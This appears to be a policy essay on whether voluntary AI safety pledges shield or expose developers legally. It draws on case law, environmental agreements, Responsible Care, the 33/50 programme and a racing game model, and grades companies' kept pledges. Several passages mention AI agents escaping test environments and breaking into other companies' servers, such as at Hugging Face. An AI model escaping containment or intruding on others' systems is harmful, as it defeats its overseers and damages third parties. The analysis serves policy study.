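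| Texas HB 149 (2025) | Find the violation through its own testing, or substantially follow a recognised risk framework | A defence against the state attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Publish safety and transparency reports, and not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly | Immunity for disasters, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage | Terms as introduced; OpenAI backed the bill |

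The protections in the Texas law and the RISE Act both seem fairly modest. The Texas law is less generous than it looks because it covers only a short list of prohibited uses, most of which require intent, and individuals couldn't sue under it anyway. The RISE Act would leave the professional responsible for the client, so a patient could still sue a doctor who relied on a bad answer.

The Illinois bill is the closest of the four to cheap insurance. A developer would mainly have to publish documents, which costs little, and in return it would no longer pay for disasters caused by ordinary carelessness. For the developer in the earlier hypothetical, complete immunity would be worth $100 million a year (2% of $5 billion), ten times the value of the lighter penalties it hoped to get from its pledge. It would also lose any financial reason it had to buy the safeguards, because it would have no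 liability left to reduce.

### The dispute over a federal liability shield

In September 2026, a dispute began over whether AI developers were asking Congress for something similar. On September 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government shouldn't give the labs "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026) reports that he urged both houses not to consider an exemption and argued that the best guarantee of safety was to make the creators liable for what they built.

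Bessent repeated the refusal on CNBC six days later. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent described companies that warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world and then wanted a "liability shield" from the government. He called this good business for them and bad business for the American people. He also said OpenAI's management was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

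The public record doesn't really support Bessent's account of what the developers wanted. He seems to have merged two different requests. Dario Amodei's essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". This was a request about antitrust law, and it would not have stopped an accident victim from suing. Bracken's other example, OpenAI's earlier support for the Illinois bill, was a request for protection from damages, but it came from one company and concerned one state. Developers may have asked for more in private.

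David Sacks made a related but better argument. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes his post telling the labs to "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". An approval process can bring immunity with it, whether or not any developer asked for immunity. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient whose balloon catheter burst during a heart procedure could not bring his claims under state law, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device before it went on sale.

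Federal approval doesn't always have this effect. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the same court let a musician who had lost part of her arm sue over a drug whose label the agency had approved. The medical device statute expressly overrides conflicting state requirements, but the drug statute has no equivalent clause for prescription medicines. Congress could therefore require approval of AI models and keep product liability, if it said so clearly. Sacks was right about the risk, but wrong if he meant that approval has to replace liability.

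At a White House meeting on November 12, members of the AI task force reportedly advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months, so that AI companies would be more willing to report serious incidents. This account comes from an unnamed official cited in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a story on a Chinese financial news site. A month before the meeting, the same task force had warned developers that it would not tolerate delayed notification.

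This has a respectable precedent. Since the 1970s, US pilots who promptly report a safety problem to NASA have been able to avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The reports help prevent crashes, and the protection doesn't cover deliberate or criminal acts. The value of the AI version will depend on whether it has similar limits. In any case, an agency can hold back only its own enforcement, so it can't waive the claims of a company whose servers an AI agent has broken into.

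### When a promise misleads customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use a pledge against a company under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices. The agency has to show that the company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices, but it doesn't have to prove intent.

Safety claims can count as deceptive. Figgie International told buyers that its heat detectors would give a family enough warning to escape a house fire. Often the detectors would not, because smoke usually reaches dangerous levels before heat does. The FTC ruled that the claims were deceptive, and a federal appeals court upheld refunds for buyers in *FTC v. Figgie International* (1993). In 2024 the agency brought a similar case against Evolv, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners to schools, over claims about what the scanners could detect.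 Evolv settled, so no court ruled on those claims.

When a company first breaks a public promise, the FTC often imposes an order about the company's future conduct but no fine. Violating that order is expensive. Facebook accepted one in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. A voluntary promise can therefore become a binding obligation, but only after the company breaks the promise and the FTC notices.

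The day after the companies signed the Accord, Ruberry (2026) reported on an FTC investigation of AI developers in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. Two weeks later, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency asked for marketing materials and records of security incidents and safeguards, which would let investigators compare what each company said with what it did. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Neither the investigation nor the lawsuit has produced a ruling.

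It is less clear whether the Accord itself could support a deception claim. The companies made their promises to the president, and few people choose a chatbot because its maker has a board committee. The nearest precedent is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), in which an activist sued Nike over press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court held that these could count as commercial speech, because Nike was addressing potential customers and describing its own business. The activist could therefore sue for false advertising. The two sides settled before any court decided whether the statements were false.

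A developer that repeated its safety commitments on a sales page would be much easier to sue. Specific wording would add to the risk, because a claim like "independent experts tested this model before release" can be proved false, while "we take safety seriously" is almost impossible to disprove. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, expects regulators to treat published safety reports and incident logs as evidence under existing consumer law. He points out that Anthropic told Claude in its test instructions that it had no internet access when it did, and that the company took about three months to find out. Those instructions were written for a model, so they deceived no consumer, but the same mistake could become a deception case if a company told its customers in a safety report that its tests ran offline.

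### When a promise misleads investors

Shareholders who lost money can also sue over a safety statement. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must show that the company said something false and important, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that the falsehood caused their loss.

General statements of principle rarely meet this test. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 over breaches of the company's code of ethics, shareholders argued that the company had misled them by promoting the code. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected the claim and called such a code "inherently aspirational". Courts would probably treat most of the Accord the same way.

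The coal company Massey Energy told investors that its safety record was among the best in the industry, and published accident rates to support this. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. Shareholders alleged that the rates were false and that inspectors had been finding serious violations for years. A federal judge allowed the suit to go ahead in 2012, and it ended in a $265 million settlement. After the first of two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018, Boeing described the aircraft "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". In 2022 it settled, without admitting or denying them, charges that it had misled investors, and paid $200 million.

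Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 shows how a company tries to protect itself from such suits. The filing devotes 90 pages to risk (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also warned that its position on safety could itself bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). An investor who has read these warnings will find it hard to claim later that the company hid the danger.

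The filing also contains a narrower version of Anthropic's promises. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will give outside evaluators a place inside its offices but will not slow development on its own. This doesn't contradict Amodei's essay, which had already made the slowdown conditional, but the tone is strikingly different. Mowshowitz thinks the company is playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

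A company has good reason to be careful in a share offering filing, because if it contains an important false statement, investors who bought the shares can recover losses from the company even if the mistake was honest. The legal protection that public companies normally have for forecasts doesn't cover an initial public offering. Warnings can also mislead. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California allowed a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, for saying that security failures might happen when it allegedly already knew of one. A developer whose models have broken into other companies' systems can't safely describe such break-ins as only a possibility.

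The State of AI, a commentary site, pointed out that Anthropic risked giving every plaintiff's lawyer a signed admission if its filing described the danger as starkly as some of its own staff did. A milder description would be contradicted by the public statements of Evan Hubinger, a current safety researcher at the company, who had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at up to 10%. No court seems to have decided a securities case over a frontier developer's safety promises, so nobody knows how explicit a company must be about the danger.

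### A company's own rules and warnings

Accident victims can also use a company's internal rules against it. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car, California's Supreme Court held that a jury could consider the police department's driving rules as evidence of what due care required. By the same reasoning, a plaintiff could show a jury that a developer's safety plan called for a test that the developer never ran.

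If courts treat a broken internal rule as evidence of negligence, stricter rules can increase a company's legal exposure, because it will break them more often. In 1898, Minnesota's Supreme Court refused to let a streetcar company's private rules set the standard of care, partly because that would penalise the companies that demanded the most of their staff. New York takes a middle course. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), its highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. California's approach is among the less forgiving, and it matters most for AI because many of the leading developers are based there.

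A pledge made after an accident is safer for the company than one made before it. Federal courts and California bar plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove that a defendant was negligent earlier, so as not to discourage repairs. The people suing OpenAI over Hugging Face therefore probably can't argue that its decision to hire an auditor under the Accord proves it should have had one in July. But anyone harmed by a later accident could ask whether the auditor was in place and what OpenAI did with the auditor's findings.

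Public warnings are also evidence. A negligent company usually owes damages only for the kinds of harm it could have foreseen, and some AI executives have described the possible harms in detail. Amodei's prediction that rogue agents might take over the internet within six months would help a plaintiff whose network was wrecked by an escaped agent. A general warning about human extinction would help less, because it gives little detail about how a smaller accident might happen.

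No court appears to have ruled on whether an executive's public warnings make a particular AI accident foreseeable. The closest case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. Her complaint relied partly on concerns that people at Google had raised about similar technology before the chatbot company existed. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including negligence. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so no jury weighed those earlier concerns.

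Executives who warn publicly about AI's dangers probably add less to their companies' legal exposure than one might expect. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a leading asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, so they could not escape liability by saying that nobody in the company had looked into the danger. Hundreds of researchers have published warnings about AI agents, so a developer that kept quiet would have trouble claiming ignorance. A clear warning to users can also help a company, since plaintiffs often sue manufacturers for failing to give one.

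### When a pledge insures and when it exposes

A pledge is most useful as insurance when a company promises something specific and achievable, does it, keeps records, and then faces a negligence claim over an accident that happened anyway. The company can show the jury what it did, and if enough of its rivals do the same, the practice becomes part of the standard of care. This protection isn't especially cheap, because the company has to do what it promised. A safe harbour can make it cheap if legislators require only published documents in return.

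A pledge creates the most legal risk when a company states as fact something that isn't true, particularly to customers or investors, and keeps saying it after its own staff have found out. A vague promise avoids most of this risk because a plaintiff can't easily show that the company broke it, but it is also poor evidence that the company took care. A company that doesn't intend to change its conduct therefore has a legal reason to promise as little as possible, in the loosest terms that will satisfy the public. Much of the Accord's wording is loose enough to suit such a company.

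The auditors that the signatories agreed to hire by December 31 could lower a company's legal exposure or raise it. Suppose an auditor reports that a test environment has a route to the internet. If the company closes the route, the report becomes good evidence of care. If it doesn't and a model escapes, the report proves that the company knew about the route. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the danger of the Pinto's fuel tank, and the company had decided against inexpensive repairs. A developer that ignored its auditor could be in a similar position, and would have done better in court without an audit.

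## When does a voluntary pledge change what a company does?

A pledge changes what a company does only if breaking it costs more, on average, than keeping it. A developer may ignore its auditor even if doing so would hurt it in court, because fixing the problem costs money this year and the lawsuit may never come.

### What a broken promise costs

Suppose a company has promised to use some safeguard. Keeping the promise costs it k, which is the price of the safeguard minus whatever the company itself gains from having it. Breaking the promise saves k, but there is a chance q that someone finds out. The company then loses F, which covers everything that follows from exposure, such as lost customers, lawsuits and stricter laws. If the company cares only about money, it keeps the promise when

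q·F > k

For the hypothetical developer that turned down safeguards, k is $150 million a year, because the safeguards would cost $200 million and save it $50 million. A public promise to buy them would have changed its decision only if being caught breaking the promise cost it more than the amounts below.

| Chance of exposure in a year | Cost of exposure needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $150m |
| 50% | $300m |
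| 10% | $1.5bn |
| 1% | $15bn |

Larger penalties can make up for infrequent checks only until they would bankrupt the developer. If a loss of $5 billion would do that, no penalty could make the developer keep its pledge unless the chance of exposure was at least 3%. The penalty in the bottom row may therefore be impossible to enforce.

Companies sometimes promise things they would have done anyway, and they keep those promises even if nobody is watching. The 2023 White House pledge to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer was probably one of these. A long list of kept promises is therefore weak evidence that pledges change what companies do, since the companies might have done most of those things without promising.

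People also have motives other than money. Some executives would be ashamed to break their word, which adds to F, and employees who took the promise seriously might tell a journalist if it were broken, which adds to q. These motives matter most when k is small.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the speaker the same whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that is informative because an insincere company would find it too expensive.

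Two hypothetical developers look the same from outside. The careful one will buy the $200 million safeguards regardless, and the careless one will buy them only if it has to. Each would gain $60 million a year, the payout in the earlier example, by promising to buy them.

If nobody ever checks, both developers sign and the public learns nothing from either signature. Now suppose that breaking the promise would cost $100 million on average. The careless developer would gain $60 million by signing, but it would then have to either bear that cost or spend a net $150 million on safeguards, so it doesn't sign. The signature is now a costly signal that customers and regulators can use to tell the two developers apart.

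Neither developer has changed its conduct, though. The careful one would have bought the safeguards without a pledge, and the careless one still hasn't bought them. A pledge would change the careless developer's conduct only if breaking it cost more than $150 million and signing it was worth more than $150 million. Tougher penalties raise only the cost of breaking the pledge, so on their own they mostly give the careless developer a better reason not to sign.

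An expensive act signals that a company is careful only if a careless company would lose more by doing it. Flying the chief executive to a signing ceremony costs both the same. Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators desks and badges is more informative, because a company with something to hide would lose more by letting them in. The difference depends on what the evaluators may look at and whether they may publish what they find.

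Even a pledge with no penalty for breaking it can be useful when everyone wants the same outcome. If developers agree on a common format for reporting security flaws, each of them benefits from using it and none has much reason to lie about its plans. But a developer can gain by letting its rivals believe it has expensive safeguards when it doesn't.

### The threat of a law

A company may sign an expensive pledge because it expects something worse if it refuses. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models this as a bargain between a regulator and a polluter. If they fail to agree on a voluntary cut in pollution, a law follows with probability p. The polluter will accept any pledge that costs less than p times the cost of the law.

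A company and its regulator can both gain from a voluntary pledge. Suppose a law would make a factory cut its emissions by 100 tonnes a year, at a cost of $10 million, and has a 50% chance of passing. The factory expects to pay $5 million, so it would accept any pledge that cost less in place of the law. The first tonnes are usually the cheapest to remove. If the cost rises with the square of the cut, $5 million pays for about 71 tonnes. A regulator who cared only about tonnes would expect 50 from waiting for the law, so any pledge between 50 and 71 tonnes would suit them both. If the law had only a 10% chance of passing, the range would fall to between 10 and 32 tonnes.

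Where the bargain falls in that range depends on who negotiates better. The companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), found that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists when there is one firm, and that a stronger threat generally produces a larger cut. A strong enough threat can bring the cut to the level that is best for society, but this is not guaranteed.

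This bargain assumes that the polluter does what it agreed to do. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, dropped that assumption, because governments can rarely enforce such agreements in court. All that his regulator can do to a polluter that breaks its word is ask the legislature for the law after all. The polluter therefore keeps the pledge only if

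C(B) ≤ δ[C(L) + x(L)]

Here C(B) is the cost of the pledged cut, C(L) is the cost of the cut the law would require, and x(L) is what the polluter would spend on lobbying to soften the law. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, accounts for the law arriving later. This is the same comparison as q·F > k, with exposure certain and the penalty delayed.

Delay can greatly reduce the present cost of a law to a company. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year would pay at most about $620 million today to avoid a law that will cost it $1 billion in five years. Glachant points out that an impatient polluter might sign a pledge with no intention of complying, just to postpone the law. Lobbying makes this worse because it weakens the law and therefore the threat. But in his model, if lobbyists can gut any bill, even a poorly kept pledge may achieve more than the law would.

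The threat of legislation also has to last after companies sign. In the insurance argument, much of a pledge's value to a company comes from making a law less likely, but the prospect of that law is also what makes the company keep the pledge. If legislators turn to other issues once the companies have signed, the companies already have most of the benefit and little to fear from breaking the pledge.

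A pledge is harder to sustain when several companies make it, because a law would apply to all of them, including those that kept their word. Each company pays the full cost of its own safeguards, but its cheating might barely affect the chance of legislation. If the law would cost the hypothetical developer $1 billion, spending $150 million on safeguards would be worthwhile only if cheating made the law at least 15 percentage points more likely. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that faces a pollution tax unless it meets a joint target. In the model, some firms still have a reason to take part, even though the others free-ride on their efforts.

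### The European carmakers

In 1998, the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised to reduce the average emissions of new cars to 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008. The Japanese and Korean associations promised to reach the same target by 2009, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009). This meant a cut of about 25% from the 1995 average of 186 grams. The pledge was much better than most because it had a numerical target, a deadline and an official test. The European Commission monitored progress and had warned that it would propose a law if the carmakers fell short.

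The carmakers began reasonably well. DieselNet's *EU* lists an interim range of 165 to 170 grams by 2003 among the agreement's terms, and EUbusiness reports that the average was down to 163 by 2004. But that 23-gram cut had taken nine years, and ACEA had four years left to cut another 23, so it would have had to more than double its pace. Cars were meanwhile getting bigger and more powerful, which suggests that carmakers were using some of their engineering progress to sell performance.

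The threat of legislation was real, but it wasn't directed at individual companies. The 140-gram target applied to ACEA's members collectively, so a company that sold heavy, profitable cars could hope that makers of small cars would bring the average down. And no company could protect itself from legislation by doing its own share. The penalty was also distant, since fines under the eventual law began in 2012, fourteen years after the pledge. At a 10% discount rate, a euro of fines in 2012 was worth 26 cents in 1998.

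New cars in the EU emitted an average of about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2008. T&E's *How Clean are Europe’s Cars?* (2009), a report by a campaign group for cleaner transport, says the failure of carmakers' voluntary commitment was already clear by 2006 and prompted the binding targets that followed. The European Commission (2010) was less critical, describing the objectives of its earlier strategy as "only partly achieved".

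The 2009 regulation set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target based on the weight of its cars. A manufacturer that missed its target had to pay a premium on every car sold. At the original rates, a company that sold a million cars and was 10 grams over its target would have owed €710 million for the year. The industry reached the 130-gram average in 2013, two years early, after cutting emissions about twice as fast as it had under the pledge.

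The regulation was probably not the only cause of the improvement. Fuel prices reached a record in 2008, and several countries had begun to tax cars by their emissions. The improvement was also smaller on the road than on the test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that cars' real emissions exceeded their official figures by about 9% in 2001 and about 40% in 2015. Large fines gave manufacturers a strong reason to do well on the test, and some apparently found ways to do so that did little to reduce emissions on the road.

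### Who punishes a member that cheats?

A threat from outside an industry may be too weak or too slow, so some industries have tried to police themselves. The US chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the failures of careless ones.

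Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt Responsible Care. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they specified activities rather than results. For example, a company had to run a programme of "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but could choose the size of the reduction, so using less office paper might have been enough. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never had.

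King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's releases from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual releases were above or below the prediction.

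Companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than others in the same line of business. In the simpler comparison, they improved more slowly than non-members after joining, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. The results suggest that membership did not speed up improvement, at least in toxic emissions. The industry's weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, but members were improving no faster than they had before the programme began.

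King and Lenox also made a version of the insurance argument. They called the programme a "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike, so any member could point to its participation after an accident. Companies with the worst records had the most to gain, which could explain why they were keen to join. The protection would last only while outsiders had trouble seeing what each member really did.

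Responsible Care members might have looked dirtier than other companies because they reported their emissions more honestly. The programme also covered more than emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated in 2013 that participation cut accidents at chemical plants by roughly two-thirds. An accident can destroy the company's own plant, so preventing one has a much lower net cost than reducing a legal emission that drifts over the neighbours. If that explains the difference, a pledge without sanctions can work for risks that fall largely on the company and fail for those that fall on other people.

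The programme later became stricter. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported on the research, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal report credited the study with directly helping to improve the programme.

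The US nuclear industry built a much tougher system ten years before Responsible Care. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting. The industry's mutual insurer uses the grades in setting premiums, so a poor grade costs the company money even if no accident follows.

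The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. King and Lenox write that INPO has twice given the regulator its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. They cite Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail and judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement INPO caused.

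Nuclear operators also had less to gain from cheating. Many were local monopolies that could recover the cost of safety from their customers, and they knew that another serious accident anywhere might close all their plants. Similarly, there are few leading AI developers, and a disaster at one would hurt the others. But they compete intensely, and no federal agency licenses their models. The Accord's auditors may inspect as thoroughly as INPO does, but they will report to each company's own directors, who can keep the findings from insurers, regulators and rivals.

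### Results that outsiders can measure

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. The EPA eventually invited 10,167 companies to join this 33/50 programme, and 1,294 did. Companies faced no penalty for refusing, dropping out or missing a target. Even so, total releases of the 17 chemicals fell by half by 1994, a year early.

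This result overstates the programme's effect, because cuts made between 1988 and 1990 counted towards the goal even though the EPA had not yet asked for them. Figures in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) allow a fairer comparison. Between 1990 and 1996, participants cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59%, while companies that didn't join cut theirs by 43%. Even the 16-point difference might have arisen because companies that already planned to cut pollution were more willing to join.

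Innes and Sam tried to remove this bias by modelling which companies would join and adjusting their estimate of the programme's effect accordingly. In a sample of 319 manufacturers, they found that joining reduced releases by more than 45% of participants' 1990 levels. Most of the reduction came in the first year, perhaps because companies started with the easiest cuts. An earlier study by Khanna and Damon had put the effect at less than 19%.

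Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, found no effect. They studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had joined. Only some of the plants had made their own commitment to the EPA. Emissions fell in both groups, and the plants with a commitment did no better than the others once the researchers accounted for other differences. They concluded that the reductions had other causes.

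That design tests something narrower than whether the programme worked. The plants without their own commitment still belonged to companies that had promised to cut emissions, and some of those companies may have made their cuts there. If so, comparing two plants with the same owner would hide the effect. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA’s Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also used records of which plants had taken part and found that participants cut their releases significantly faster. They argue that earlier studies had obscured the effect by treating a whole company as a participant when only some of its plants were. In another study of individual plants, *Inducing pollution prevention adoption*, participants were 38% more likely to adopt pollution-prevention practices.

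The programme probably had some effect, but the size of that effect is very uncertain. Comparing participants with non-participants might even understate it, because companies that never signed also had a reason to cut pollution if they feared that a law would follow if the voluntary effort failed.

Innes and Sam also found that a participating company's plants received about 37% fewer inspections by 1995, although the EPA had said that joining would not affect enforcement. Companies that had recently faced enforcement action were 12 percentage points more likely to join. As with the oil companies that gave to charity, those that most needed goodwill were the most eager to get it. But if Innes and Sam are right about emissions, the public received a large benefit in exchange for the lighter scrutiny.

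Researchers can argue about 33/50 in such detail, and could study Responsible Care at all, only because federal law made participants and non-participants report the same chemicals every year. Without that law, the companies would have chosen which reductions to publicise, and non-participants might have published nothing. Nobody publishes a comparable annual figure for every frontier developer, such as how often its models escaped a test environment per thousand tests, so an outsider would have trouble telling whether the Accord had reduced escapes.

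### Promises between rivals

A company loses more by keeping a pledge if a rival uses the delay to get ahead. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing over about 100 rounds to build a dominant AI system. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money and limit it to a speed of 1, or skip them and move at a speed of 1.5. The developers share a small market in proportion to their speed, and the winner receives a very large prize, which they split if they finish together. A developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

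With the paper's main settings and a 50% chance of disaster, the average payoffs per round come out as follows.

| Choices | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both take precautions | 51 | 51 |
| A skips them, B takes them | 76.2 | 0.6 |
| Both skip them | 38.5 | 38.5 |

Each developer earns more by skipping precautions, whatever the other does, but if both skip them, each earns 38.5 per round instead of the 51 it would earn if both took them. Taking precautions reduces a developer's earnings by 25.2 per round if its rival also takes them, and by 37.9 if the rival doesn't. The amount a company loses by keeping its pledge, k, therefore depends partly on whether other companies keep theirs, so one broken pledge can make the next more likely.

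At these settings, this conflict arises only when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. In that range, the two developers would be better off with precautions but tend to end up without them. Below that range, they are better off when both skip precautions. Above it, skipping them is so dangerous that safe behaviour spreads by itself.

Han and colleagues then let the developers make a safety agreement before the race. It takes effect only if both agree. A developer can follow one of five strategies:

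- sign, take precautions as long as the other also signs, and punish a partner that cheats;
- sign and take precautions on the same terms, but leave the punishing to others;
- sign and then skip precautions;
- refuse to sign and openly skip precautions;
- refuse to sign but take precautions anyway.

In the main version, punishment cuts the cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, making it slower than a developer that takes precautions. The punisher also slows itself down. In another version, an outside institution punishes the cheater, so the wronged developer loses no speed by punishing. The researchers simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most, and calculated how common each strategy would be in the long run.

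Without punishment, an agreement would do little good. A developer that signed and cheated would earn 76.2 while its honest partner earned 0.6, and other developers would copy the cheat. When punishment is effective and does little harm to the punisher, the strategy of signing, complying and punishing dominates for much of the middle range of risk. If punishing does more harm to the punisher, some cheats survive. In the paper's less efficient case, the punisher also loses 1 from its own speed, which brings a careful developer to a complete stop, so few companies would enforce the agreement.

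Signing has effects that punishment alone doesn't. Developers that honour the agreement take precautions only with a partner that has also signed, so a company that refuses can't profit from their restraint. When risk is low, developers can refuse to sign and carry on without penalty. A rule that punished every developer for skipping precautions would discourage them even when risk is low, and this loss, by the model's measure, is the "over-regulation" in the title.

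The model therefore supports agreements that companies are free to decline but that penalize them for breaking their commitments once they join. Han and colleagues suggest enforcing such agreements through legal contracts, which would turn the pledge into a binding obligation. The White House Accord has no contract and no agreed punishment, so it is closer to the version of the model in which companies gain by breaking their commitments.

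The model's biggest omission is harm to people outside the race. A disaster wipes out the gains of the developer that caused it but harms no bystanders. When Han and colleagues describe risk-taking as collectively better at low levels of risk, they mean better for developers as a group. If an accident could also disable a hospital's computers, precautions would be worth taking at much lower levels of risk than the model implies, and the freedom to refuse would look less attractive.

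Cheating is also easy to see in the model, but a real developer can hide a skipped test for months. The model leaves out how one company would slow another down. Real developers could refuse to share research or computing power with a cheat, but antitrust law limits how far competitors may organise such a boycott. An institution with legal powers could impose the penalty more easily if it had access to the evidence.

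### What to check in a pledge

For any particular pledge, these are the things to look for:

- The company has promised something that it wouldn't have done anyway.
- The promise is specific enough, and applies to each company separately, so that outsiders can tell who has broken it.
- Someone independent checks often, using information that the company can't select, and can tell people outside the company what they find.
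- Exposure brings a penalty that falls mainly on the company that broke its word, arrives soon, and outweighs the savings once multiplied by the chance of getting caught.
- Refusing to sign is also costly, for example because a strict law is likely, and that pressure continues after the signing.
- The main rivals face the same terms, so that a company that keeps its promise doesn't lose the race to one that breaks it.

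## Have AI companies kept their pledges?

AI companies have kept promises that required little of them more often than those that required a lot, and they have rewritten several of the more demanding ones before having to fulfill them. In an important exception, OpenAI held back part of its training in August 2026, as its own safety policy required.

It is too early to judge the White House Accord. When Stan wrote about it on December 6, 2026, its first deadlines were more than three weeks away. The older pledges have a longer record.

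### The latest grades

The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, which range from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute gathered public documents up to June 3 and answers to a survey that five of the companies completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged the results.

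| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F |

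The last column covers a company's plans for preventing the worst outcomes, such as people losing control of very powerful AI.

These grades don't measure compliance with pledges, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still get a D. The grades also cover Alibaba and DeepSeek, which signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. Companies get credit on one indicator for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised.

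According to the index, however, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. The reviewers called this "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

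### Rewriting the promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known of these promises in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain capability level, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If the company couldn't provide them, it would pause. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update so far.

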